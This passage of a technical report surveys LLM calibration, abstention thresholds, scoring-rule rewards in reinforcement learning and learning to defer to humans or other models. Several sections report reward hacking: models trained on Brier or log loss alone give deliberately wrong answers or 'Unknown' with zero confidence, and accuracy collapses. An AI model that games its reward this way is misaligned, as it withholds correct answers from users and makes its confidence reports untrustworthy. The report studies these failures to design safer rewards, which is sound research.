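A developer can have a program apply the threshold instead of relying on the model to do it. In Moon's version, the model always gives its best guess, and a program recalibrates P(True) with isotonic regression and releases the answer only if the resulting probability is above t. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase the number of answers. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the extra line. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0.

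| Threshold | Share answered, model decides | Share answered, program decides | Score, model decides | Score, program decides | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The best possible score comes from answering exactly the questions on which the model's guess is right. The program did clearly better than the models at t = 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 could be noise, and at 0.9 both scores are close to 0. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions, because when Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the program didn't choose noticeably better ones than the models did.

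The method also depends on calibration data that resemble the questions in use. Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. At t = 0.75, the program then answered 29% of the questions and scored −0.066, worse than never answering. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. Without recalibration, P(True) also did worse than never answering at t = 0.75. For OLMo 3, 100 labeled questions were too few to beat never answering at that threshold, but 200 were enough.

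### Decisions and stated confidence as penalties grow

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, to either give an answer and a confidence or reply "ABSTAIN". Wrong answers carried penalties of up to 100. The questions came from GSM8K (128 grade-school mathematics questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (128 very hard questions from many fields).

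The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty grew, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But their abstention rates hardly changed either. The table covers penalties of 10 or more, for which the threshold is at least 91%. It compares the models' own decisions with those of a program that answers only when the stated confidence reaches the threshold, using the same points as the previous table.

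| Model and test | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score, own decisions | Score, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 86% | 16% | −0.18 | 0.007 |
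| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 95% | 42% | −0.06 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 83% | 16% | −0.11 | 0.002 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The GPQA results support this for the better-calibrated models. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was close to its accuracy, and a program using that confidence to decide when to answer would have avoided almost all of the loss. GPT-5-nano was the most extreme case. Its average confidence was 68%, well below the threshold, but it kept answering, so its decisions matched its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time.

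The results on Humanity's Last Exam support the conclusion less well. The program improved the scores of all ten models, but each still did worse than if it had never answered, because the models' stated confidence was far too high. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was too low, and the program slightly lowered its average score across all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

The prompt may partly explain why the models didn't abstain more often. It gave the penalty but not the threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means answering only when its confidence is above 91%. It also told the models to provide their best answer, which could have encouraged them to answer regardless of the penalty. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that told models to decide based on their confidence and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference, but the second prompt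 also asked for a best answer.

### Which explanation fits?

Models might answer too often because they have no usable estimate of their chances of being right, because they don't use the estimate they have, or because the wording of the prompt largely decides whether they abstain. For the small open models, wording had by far the largest effect on how often they abstained. With the extra line in the prompt, they answered only 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. They evidently had some information about which answers were right and used it to choose among questions, but they didn't answer fewer questions as the threshold rose.

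A model can score well even when it hardly responds to the threshold. OLMo 2 32B, a larger open model, scored 0.33 with a penalty of 3, well above the score for always abstaining, but it abstained 40% of the time at t = 0.5, 36% at t = 0.75 and 37% at t = 0.9. A high abstention rate can be just as misleading. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the final OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time at t = 0.75, and all 24 of its answers were wrong.

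The case study of the four frontier models can't separate the explanations, because it didn't collect their confidence. An evaluator could do so by adding three measurements on the same questions:

- Changing the wording at a fixed threshold, and the threshold with fixed wording, would show which one moves abstention.
- Supplying the probability would show whether a model can apply a threshold when it doesn't need its own estimate.
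- Applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence with a program would show whether the confidence is good enough to use. The program should beat both the model's own decisions and constant abstention before anyone concludes that the model ignored a useful estimate.

The result of the last comparison depends on how the evaluator grades abstentions. Moon found that many replies graded as abstentions didn't begin by declining. When a simple program graded replies by looking for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence, several models appeared almost never to abstain, and some conclusions changed about whether the models' decisions followed their confidence.

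The finding that small models barely respond to a threshold doesn't directly apply to frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally abstained more as the threshold rose, while Moon's four final checkpoints showed no detectable increase in abstention between t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 on similar questions. In three model families, the larger model also responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. Earlier studies that Moon summarizes found that large models, too, responded only partially to thresholds. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

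Both the small models and the four frontier models scored worse at high thresholds than they would have by always abstaining, which makes this the more general result. Even so, it may not hold for the stronger models that have since replaced them. The studies also used questions that a model answers in one reply, whereas a coding agent can run tests before deciding whether to submit its work, which could give it a much better estimate of whether the work is correct.

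### How current leaderboards count abstention

Some evaluations of frontier models now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for an abstention, then scales the average to a range of −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it never answers, or if it answers everything and is right half the time. In the original comparison, one model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%.

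According to Kalai and colleagues, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 uses the same points in what it calls a net score. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers, so they don't imply a particular threshold.

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. That penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but the threshold is too low for a user who needs answers that are at least 90% reliable. The size of the penalty also affected the ranking when Kalai and colleagues tested four models. With a stated penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored best and Claude Opus 4.5 worst, and with a penalty of 9 they swapped places. A leaderboard with a single penalty also can't show whether a model adjusts when the penalty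 changes, because that requires asking the same questions under at least two stated thresholds.

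## What happens when a model is trained on the score?

Training a model on the score changes how it behaves, unlike scoring a finished model. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has the model produce several responses to each question, gives each response a reward, and adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely. If the reward is the confidence report's score, training changes anything that affects that score, including the answer.

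A proper scoring rule is a poor reward on its own, because a model can get a perfect Brier loss by deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with only the Brier loss or only the log loss as its penalty. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four sets of mathematics and reading questions.

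### Rewarding the answer and the report together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer:

reward = y − (r − y)².

A right answer with a report of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same report earns −0.64. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − (r − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (r − p)².

An honest report removes the last term and leaves p². Since p² rises with p, the model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its probability honestly. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. With honest reports, their average rewards are 0.36 and 0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 gets a reward of 0. The reward is twice the average over users' thresholds derived earlier. The proof assumes that the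 report has no other effect, such as affecting whether the agent may act.

### When the penalty is too large

The result depends on the size of the penalty. If the Brier loss counts double, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better to give a surely wrong answer and report 0. The log loss causes the same problem when p is below about 65%. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report:

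| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward that makes honest reporting best will never favor a less likely answer if and only if a right answer reported with 0 confidence receives at least as much reward as a wrong answer reported with 0 confidence. The ordinary Brier penalty meets this condition because both answers receive 0. The double penalty doesn't, because the right answer receives −1. With the log loss, the right answer receives minus infinity, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough.

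Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper rule works if the bonus for correctness is large enough. Some unbounded penalties are safe too. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested uses the Behavioral Alignment Score's formula. Its penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit, but right and wrong answers reported with 0 confidence both earn 0, so the reward passes the test.

Tan and colleagues then checked whether models learn to exploit unsafe rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source passages per question at random:

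| Reward in training | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Under the unsafe rewards, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reducing the weight of the log loss to 0.19 avoided the problem in practice, because giving up then gives a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

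The model didn't always find the loophole. The double Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, DeepMath, but by less than half a percentage point on the hard questions of another, BigMath. A developer who tested the reward only on BigMath could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

A log reward can also lead a model to abstain for the wrong reason. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that applies a log reward to the stated confidence and gives no bonus for correctness. After this training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions, up from 0.2%. The grader counts an abstention as wrong, so "I don't know" with a confidence of 0 gets the best possible score. An attempt with a 5% chance of success, reported honestly, does worse,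 with an expected log loss of 0.20. A Llama model trained the same way reported a confidence of 0 on about a third of the questions but abstained on only 7%, so it usually gave an answer even when it reported 0.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They compared their reward with training on correctness alone, and with adding a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six tests that weren't used in training:

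| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

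The model trained only on correctness had a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its error rate, which is what it would get by reporting 100% confidence on every question. Training on the combined reward nearly eliminated this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. But most of the improvement in Brier score, to 0.21, could have come from learning the overall success rate, because always reporting 62% would have scored about 0.24.

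On mathematics, the combined reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The second model was just as well calibrated there and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Training one model to do both jobs therefore had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

Damani and colleagues also had their model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, so they tested whether the analysis or the reward caused the gains. The reward caused most of them. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained on the score left out the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its average response length fell from 249 to 113 tokens.

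### Rewarding agreement between answers

Yu and colleagues train a model without asking it to state its confidence. The model answers each question eight times. A right answer earns the usual point for correctness plus a bonus that grows with the share of the other answers that agree with it, while a wrong answer earns a bonus that grows with the share that disagree. After training, they estimate the model's confidence from how widely 16 sampled answers vary in meaning.

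For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this confidence had an average ECE of 0.11 to 0.13 over four question sets, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for models trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Its AUROC was also better, at 0.80 to 0.87 compared with 0.68 to 0.70.

If the share of agreeing answers counts as a confidence report, the bonus is the linear score, which is improper, so the better calibration didn't come from a proper rule. When the model was trained on the bonus alone, without the point for correctness, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model can earn almost the full bonus by giving wrong answers that all differ.

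The comparison favored the new method in two ways. The new method used 16 answers per question, while the stated-confidence methods used one, and the model trained with the Brier penalty had source paragraphs in training but not in the test. When Yu and colleagues gave a Qwen model the paragraphs in three tests, the average ECE was 0.085 for the agreement reward and 0.101 for correctness minus the Brier loss. Training on correctness alone, with confidence taken from the spread of answers, gave 0.094.

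### The same incentive, different forecasters

When a model forecasts events it can't affect, it has no answer to sabotage, and a proper score can be the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five strictly proper rules in separate runs. Two were *beta scores*, which weight the decision thresholds unevenly. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The table gives results on 965 new questions, with the log score converted to a loss:

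| Reward in training | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training on each of the five rules improved the Brier score significantly. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model had the best log loss, but their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005, which is far too small a difference to establish with 965 questions. Differences this small also varied when Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with other random seeds.

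The Brier-trained and log-trained models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information about the outcome, and less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). The Brier-trained model gained the most information, while the log-trained model had the least noise of the five models. This contrast held across three seeds. Averaging several forecasts removes noise, so a user who can average forecasts may prefer the Brier-trained model, while one who acts on a single forecast may prefer the log-trained model.

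Scoring rules with the same ideal report can train different forecasters because training compares only the reports that the model happens to produce. Suppose an event occurs after the model has given it a 1% chance in one response and 5% in another. The 5% report's log loss is lower by 1.61 and its Brier loss by 0.078. If the reports were 50% and 54% instead, the 54% report's log loss would be lower by 0.077 and its Brier loss by 0.038. The log reward therefore favors the better report about 21 times as strongly in the first pair as in the second, while the Brier reward favors it only about twice as strongly.

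A common training step can cancel the incentive for honesty. Many developers divide the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. With two forecasts per question, the better one then gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores were. The higher forecast scores better whenever the event occurs, so training pushes forecasts up to 1 if the event's probability p is above one half and down to 0 if it is below. Turtel and colleagues left this step out to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

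### Training to abstain or filtering the answers

A developer who wants a model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold t can either reward it for doing so or filter its answers from outside, as Moon's program did. Two studies from 2026 compare these approaches.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests both with Qwen3-14B. The reinforcement learning used Chow's rule as the reward, at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The first filter recalibrated the model's P(True) on 500 trivia questions. The second, called a learned selector, was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was right, then recalibrated in the same way. The table averages the results at two new thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, and uses the best of four reinforcement-learning variants:

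| Method | TriviaQA score | Share answered | Error rate | NQ-Open score | Share answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |
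| Never answers | 0 | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none |

The selector clearly beat the P(True) filter on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning did much better than prompting alone, but the differences among its variants varied across random seeds. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, every method scored worse than never answering, because the training and calibration questions all came from TriviaQA.

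The trained model also barely responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by two percentage points, while the selector's share fell from about 41% to 21%. One possible reason is that training compares each reward with the average for the same question. If all the responses are answers, a right one earns one point more than a wrong one whatever the threshold, so the threshold affects training only when the responses include both answers and abstentions. The experiment was also small, with 504 questions per run, so it doesn't show that more training would fail.

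Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. A method can then lower its error rate only by getting more answers right or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong. Of the 70 answers left, 15 are wrong, or 21%. If training also corrects four of those 15, the error rate falls to 16%, although the choice of what to withhold is no better.

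Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of abstention training came from better answers. They studied TruthRL, which rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions the trained models abstained on were ones the original models would have got wrong. A filter based on the spread of sampled answers did about as well, at 84.6%, without training the model.

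They therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a filter based on a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The table gives average error rates at the coverage of each abstention-trained model:

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
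| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that include "I don't know", and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Models trained for accuracy and paired with a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards. Their average advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 percentage points. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points on average.

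The filter's clearer advantage is that a developer can change its cut-off without retraining. The three versions of TruthRL had abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine cases, the share of questions they answered differed by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, the model answered 38% of questions at the lowest threshold and 46% at the highest, although a higher threshold should lead it to answer fewer.

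Zhang and colleagues set each filter's cut-off to match a given coverage, so their results show how well the filter ranks answers. They don't show whether it would meet a stated threshold of 90%, which also requires calibration. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama, so the developer should fit the filter after that training.

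### New tasks, imperfect training and missing information

Calibration learned in training carries over only partly to other tasks. Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the six other tests. It was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. Larger models can do worse. When Yu and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-32B and tested it without source paragraphs, its average ECE was 0.41, compared with 0.20 before training (though the untrained model's confidence came from agreement among its answers). The missing paragraphs may explain part of this, but deployed agents also face conditions that differ from their training.

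A proper scoring rule does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. A reward that uses the formula of the Behavioral Alignment Score gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly. Yet Tan and colleagues found that models trained with this reward had 33% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when training rewarded correctness alone. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy after training, even when the reward is provably safe.

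Training also can't give a report information that the model lacks. Suppose a model will get half of its questions right but can't tell which half. Its best report is 50% on every question, which scores 0.25 on average if the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss. A model that could tell the two halves apart would score 0.50 with the same answers. The reward therefore favors learning the distinction, but the model can learn it only if something in the question or in its own processing separates the two groups.

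The model learns to predict how its answer will be graded, which may differ from whether the answer is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* grades answers by whether they match a reference answer. A human review of 150 selected responses found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong. A model trained perfectly on such grades would report the chance that its answer matches the reference, so it would look underconfident to a user who can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently.

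## When should an agent defer to another decision maker?

The value of abstaining is fixed in advance, but the value of deferring depends on how well the other party would do. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug with probability p and an engineer could fix it with probability q. Count a fixed bug as 1 and an unfixed one as 0, and let c be the cost of asking the engineer in the same units. If a fix is worth $100 and the engineer's time costs $2, c is 0.02. Acting is worth p on average and deferring is worth q − c, so an honest agent should defer when

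q − c > p.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule is optimal for a *cascade*, in which a model that uses less compute goes first and can pass a case to one that uses more. A wrong decision about whether to defer loses the difference between q − c and p, so it matters little when the two values are close.

An agent with a 70% chance of success should act if the only alternative is a human with a 60% chance. An agent with a 90% chance should defer to a human with a 99% chance if asking lowers the expected payoff by 0.02, because 0.97 is more than 0.90. A rule that defers whenever confidence is below 80% gets both cases wrong. No other cut-off works for both, because the agent would have to act at 70% and defer at 90%.

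### When one threshold is enough

If the other party's chance of success, q, is the same on every task, the agent can use a single threshold and defer whenever p is below q − c. Chow's rule for abstention is the special case in which the other party is always right. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, more generally, a threshold on p does as well as the full rule if ranking tasks by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. This can hold even when both parties find the same tasks hard, as long as q varies less than p.

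The condition fails when the second party is a specialist. In one experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger model that they had trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. A confidence threshold sent the larger model every picture on which the first model had low confidence, including many pictures without dogs, which the larger model classified poorly. Taking the larger model's confidence into account as well gave clearly better accuracy. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, this hardly helped.

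Deferring whenever confidence falls below a threshold also wastes effort on cases that nobody can get right. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in some categories, so both models performed at chance on them. The first model's confidence was low on those pictures, so the threshold sent them to the second model, which was no more accurate.

### The second forecast

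An agent that assesses itself perfectly can therefore still defer badly. Agent B from the earlier example reports its true success rates, 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. Suppose an engineer would succeed on 95% of the easy tasks but 20% of the hard ones, which involve a programming language the engineer rarely uses. Asking the engineer carries a penalty of 0.02, and half the tasks are hard.

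| Policy | Success rate | Success rate minus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does every task | 60% | 0.600 |
| Engineer does every task | 57.5% | 0.555 |
| Agent defers the hard tasks | 55% | 0.540 |
| Agent defers the easy tasks | 62.5% | 0.615 |

Deferring the tasks the agent is least confident about is the worst of these policies, even though every confidence report is correct. To find the best policy, the agent also needs to forecast the engineer's success.

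That forecast can have its own proper score. Let s be the forecast and z the engineer's outcome, 1 or 0. The Brier loss (s − z)² is lowest on average when s = q, for the same reason that (r − y)² is lowest when r = p. If the agent defers whenever s − c > r, a wrong decision loses at most |r − p| + |s − q|, so the loss is small when both forecasts are accurate. If both forecasts are 10 points too high, the errors cancel and the decision is still right.

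Only the difference between the two chances matters, so an evaluator can score a forecast of that difference directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to predict z − y, which is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. A forecast of q − p minimizes the expected squared error. Their network takes only the first model's output as input, so it can decide whether to defer without running the second. It beat a confidence threshold in the specialist, random-label and changed-data experiments, but it can overfit. When the specialist's training data included 8% of the other pictures, which made its mistakes harder to predict, the network did much better on its own training data than on new pictures.

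### Outcomes that nobody observes

In ordinary use only one party acts on each task, so either y or z is missing, which can mislead an evaluator. If agent B follows the best policy, the engineer sees only easy tasks and succeeds on 95% of them. An evaluator who assumed the same rate on hard tasks would send those to the engineer too, and success on them would fall from 30% to 20%.

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat this as a causal inference problem and distinguish two situations. In the first, the evaluator can still run the model on the cases it deferred, as an online platform could with posts that it sent to human moderators. The effect of deferring on each of those cases is then the human's score minus the model's, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. An evaluator can often run a coding agent on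 deferred cases too, using a copy of the files after the engineer has taken over.

In the other situation, each case has an answer only from the party that handled it. For example, a hospital may not be able to have doctors diagnose every patient that a model has handled. Palomba and colleagues then use a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral cut-off. If both parties' success rates change smoothly with the score that decides deferral, a jump in success at the cut-off measures the effect of deferring. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, so it can't show whether the system should defer far more or far less.

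A more direct solution is to have both parties attempt a small random sample of tasks. The evaluator should draw the sample without regard to the agent's reports, so the agent can't influence which of its forecasts count.

### Learning to defer

The methods so far add a deferral rule to models that already exist. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model and the rule together to minimize the loss of the whole system. With d = 1 for deferring and d = 0 for acting, the objective is the average of

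(1 − d) × (model's loss) + d × (other party's loss + cost of asking).

Training a model to defer is equivalent to training it to abstain at a fixed penalty if the other decision maker's loss is the same in every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A model trained to abstain would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

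Madras and colleagues tested the idea on data about criminal defendants and hospital patients. They simulated the decision makers because real decision data were hard to obtain, and human mistakes may be less regular than simulated ones. In one test, the decision maker had information the model lacked but gave inconsistent answers for one group, which made it less accurate than the model overall. The best combination of the two still outperformed either alone, because the model learned to defer mostly on the group that the decision maker handled reliably. Models trained only to abstain didn't get this benefit.

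#### Why some training losses fail

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study the case where the model and the expert each have a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This loss is hard to minimize directly because a small change in the model usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, which gives no indication of how to improve it. Developers instead train with a smoother loss, but the model that minimizes the smoother loss may not minimize the original one.

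One natural training loss uses log loss for the model and error rate for the expert. With unlimited data, the model learns the true probabilities, and its average log loss equals the entropy of the outcome. The system therefore learns to defer when this entropy exceeds the expert's error rate, although it should defer only when the model's error rate exceeds the expert's. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the expert is right 80% of the time. The model should answer, because its error rate is 0.1 and the expert's is 0.2. But the entropy is 0.325 nats, so the system defers. More data can't correct this, because the wrong deferral rule minimizes the loss.

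Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more category that the model can choose. Their loss is

−ln(share given to the right answer) − [expert is right] × ln(share given to "defer"),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not, and the shares add up to 1. With unlimited data, an answer with probability p of being right gets a share of p/(1 + q), and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). The largest share therefore goes to "defer" exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert's chance is 0.6, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model answers. If the expert's chance is 0.8, they are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and it defers.

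One experiment compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with simulated experts who were perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. The classifier alone was right about 90% of the time. The "two forecasts" method trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert is right, then uses whichever answer, the classifier's or the expert's, is predicted more likely to be right.

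| Categories the expert knows | Expert alone | Mixed loss | Two forecasts | "Defer" as a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 55% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| 7 of 10 | 73% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 91% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |

Even an expert who was right only 55% of the time improved the system. A version of the mixed loss that also applied a log loss to the expert's mistakes led to the opposite of the failure expected from the theory. The classifier memorized its training pictures, its training loss fell to almost zero, and the system learned to defer almost never to the two weaker experts.

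Training the parties' forecasts separately also has the right minimum, but a small model can't learn everything. If the expert handles one group of cases perfectly, the model should use its limited capacity on the other group, and a model trained without regard to the expert won't. Limited data has a similar effect. With 2,000 training pictures and an expert who knew five categories, the joint method was right 70% of the time, while the separate forecasts were right 62% of the time.

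The joint loss can also give impossible estimates of the expert's chance of success. The estimate is d/(1 − d), where d is the share given to "defer", so it is above 1 whenever d is above one half. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) replaces the loss with one that estimates the expert's chance directly. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) traces the problem to the loss treating "defer" and the ordinary answers symmetrically, and obtains calibrated estimates by treating them differently. Calibrated estimates let a developer change the penalty for asking later without retraining.

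A guarantee that holds with unlimited data also assumes that the model can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several of these losses lack a guarantee for models that can represent only some rules. Minimizing one of these losses may not find a model that makes no mistakes when paired with the expert, even if one of the chosen kind exists.

### How well does a system defer?

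To evaluate deferral, researchers usually plot the joint success rate against the share of cases deferred. If the agent succeeds at rate a and the other party at rate b, deferring a random share d of the cases gives a joint success rate of (1 − d)a + db. A joint rate above this baseline shows that the agent chose well which cases to defer. If the joint rate is also higher than both a and b, the two parties together are more accurate than either would be handling every case alone.

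In agent B's example, deferring half the tasks at random succeeds 58.75% of the time. Success rises to 62.5% if the agent defers the easy half and falls to 55% if it defers the hard half. The agent alone succeeds 60% of the time. A system can beat random deferral and still do worse than one party alone, so evaluators should report both comparisons, along with the resources spent on asking.

#### Fast models and a slower reasoner

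*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) applied these measures to small, fast models that choose commands in the video game Doom and can defer to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The test had 600 questions from 42 games, and an answer counted as right if it matched a rule-based program's. The slower model alone was right 69% of the time. In the table, each fast model defers the 30% of decisions in which it is least confident.

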